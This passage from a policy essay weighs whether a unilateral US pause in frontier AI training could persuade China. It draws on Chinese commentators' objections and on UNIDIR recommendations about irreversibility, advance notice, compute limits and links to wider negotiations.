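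Commentary in the Global Times was much more hostile than the foreign ministry. Besides publishing its "Cold War playbook" editorial, the newspaper interviewed Chinese analysts who thought that American companies and officials disagreed less than they seemed to. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a country finding it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Two days later, the Global Times article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were expanding their computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to keep their dominance of the market.

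Some of the commentators had more specific objections. Stan reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and that Xiang Ligang, another telecoms analyst, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to limit its access to chips. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society's policy institute in the United States, raised this last point from Beijing's perspective, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wanted it while restricting China's access to computing power.

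A newspaper under party control chooses which experts to quote, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese analysts think in general. Their complaints still help predict how a real pause would look. An American halt would contradict Ma's prediction, because the companies would stop while their Chinese competitors continued. The halt would also be hard to describe as an attempt to freeze the race, since China would be free to overtake. It would not address Xiang's complaint unless Washington also changed its export controls.

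Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, raised a different difficulty. According to Stan's *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026), he thought Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones described and should "speed up their pace". In a fuller Chinese account, 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), Xu added that Chinese developers would naturally judge the risks as the Americans do once they reached a high enough level.

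If Xu is right, Chinese laboratories would join a pause only after they had caught up. In the example with a nine-month lead, catching up would take about 13 months, and the United States would then have no lead to protect. A six-month pause would end long before China was ready to respond. Xu has a commercial reason to want Chinese laboratories to build faster, because Huawei sells AI chips, but the argument doesn't depend on his motive, and American engineers also became more worried as their own models improved. Washington might shorten the wait by showing Chinese researchers what its most advanced models had done in tests, although this could also help them build similar models.

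Three months later, opinion among researchers had not obviously softened. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee advising on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding back the technology. An adviser's remarks don't commit the government, but they suggest that an American pause would meet resistance even among Chinese experts who favour safety rules.

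### Could a pause follow the UNIDIR advice?

Bidgood and Revill end their study with recommendations for states that want to act alone, based on three cases involving nuclear and biological weapons. They caution that three cases are too few for general conclusions. Some of the advice would suit an AI pause well, but some conflicts with the reasons for having one.

Washington could tell Beijing privately about a pause before announcing it, because the two governments now have a forum for doing so. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a dialogue planned for Shenzhen that would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But advance warning would be very valuable to anyone trading shares in AI companies, and members of Congress would be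 furious that Chinese officials had known first. So the notice might have to be as short as the few hours Bush gave Gorbachev in 1991. That was enough then, but the two leaders already trusted each other to some extent, and Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will read such signals correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

**Similar stages of modernisation.** A pause would fail this test. Bidgood and Revill found that unilateral measures may work better once weapons development has levelled off, as it had on both sides by 1991. The gap in benchmark scores between American and Chinese AI is small, but both are still advancing quickly, and neither country has finished a generation of models that it could be content with for several years. Xu's remarks suggest that many Chinese developers still feel they are behind, which makes this a bad time to ask them to stop. Waiting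 for development to level off, the obvious advice for nuclear weapons, could mean waiting until after the AI systems that advocates of a pause want to prevent have been built.

**Costly steps that are hard to reverse.** A pause would easily be costly enough, but making it irreversible would be hard. The government could make companies cancel chip orders or power contracts, which would take months to replace. It could have them destroy chips, though newer ones would soon make those obsolete anyway. Selling the chips would let somebody else train with them. A company could delete an unreleased model, but nobody outside could be sure that it had not kept a copy. A law that fixed the length of the pause would probably make it hardest to reverse, because Congress would have to vote again to end it early.

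Each of these steps also weakens the threat to resume, on which Irving's and Lifland's plans both depend. A compromise would be to make the pause difficult to reverse for the first few months and leave the country free to resume after that. If China moved at 0.7 of the American pace, it would gain 2.1 months during a fixed three-month pause, a loss that a country nine months ahead could survive.

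To pause AI development, Washington would have to define which work must stop. A limit on the computing power used in a single training run is easy to state, but companies could divide the work into smaller runs or improve an existing model. A ban on all research that makes models more capable would close those gaps, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment. The computing limit would slow AI less than the ban, but compliance would be easier to prove. That makes it the better choice for a first step meant to persuade Beijing, provided the government admits what the limit leaves out.

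**Links to wider talks.** Bidgood and Revill also advise states to build on earlier successes, set out their future negotiating positions and prepare for talks. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are two such successes, though modest. A pause announced together with a draft agreement would give Chinese officials something to respond to besides the halt. Chinese critics have raised export controls from the start, so the draft would also have to address them, even if only by stating when the United States would relax them.

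In the study's annex, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao suggests letting other countries take the credit. Zhao thinks Moscow and Beijing now oppose even sensible proposals more strongly when they come from Washington, and cites their response to the anti-satellite pledge as an example. Only the United States can halt American AI training, but a group of countries outside the rivalry could propose the general rule at the United Nations, which China already calls the main channel for governing AI.

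Zhao's account of missile launches also suggests how China might respond. China has resisted a formal agreement to notify the United States of its launches, yet it now does so case by case. After an American pause, Beijing might likewise refuse to announce its own but quietly tell a laboratory to postpone a large training run. American officials would then have to recognise an undeclared halt from satellite and electricity data, which are also poor proof of an American halt.
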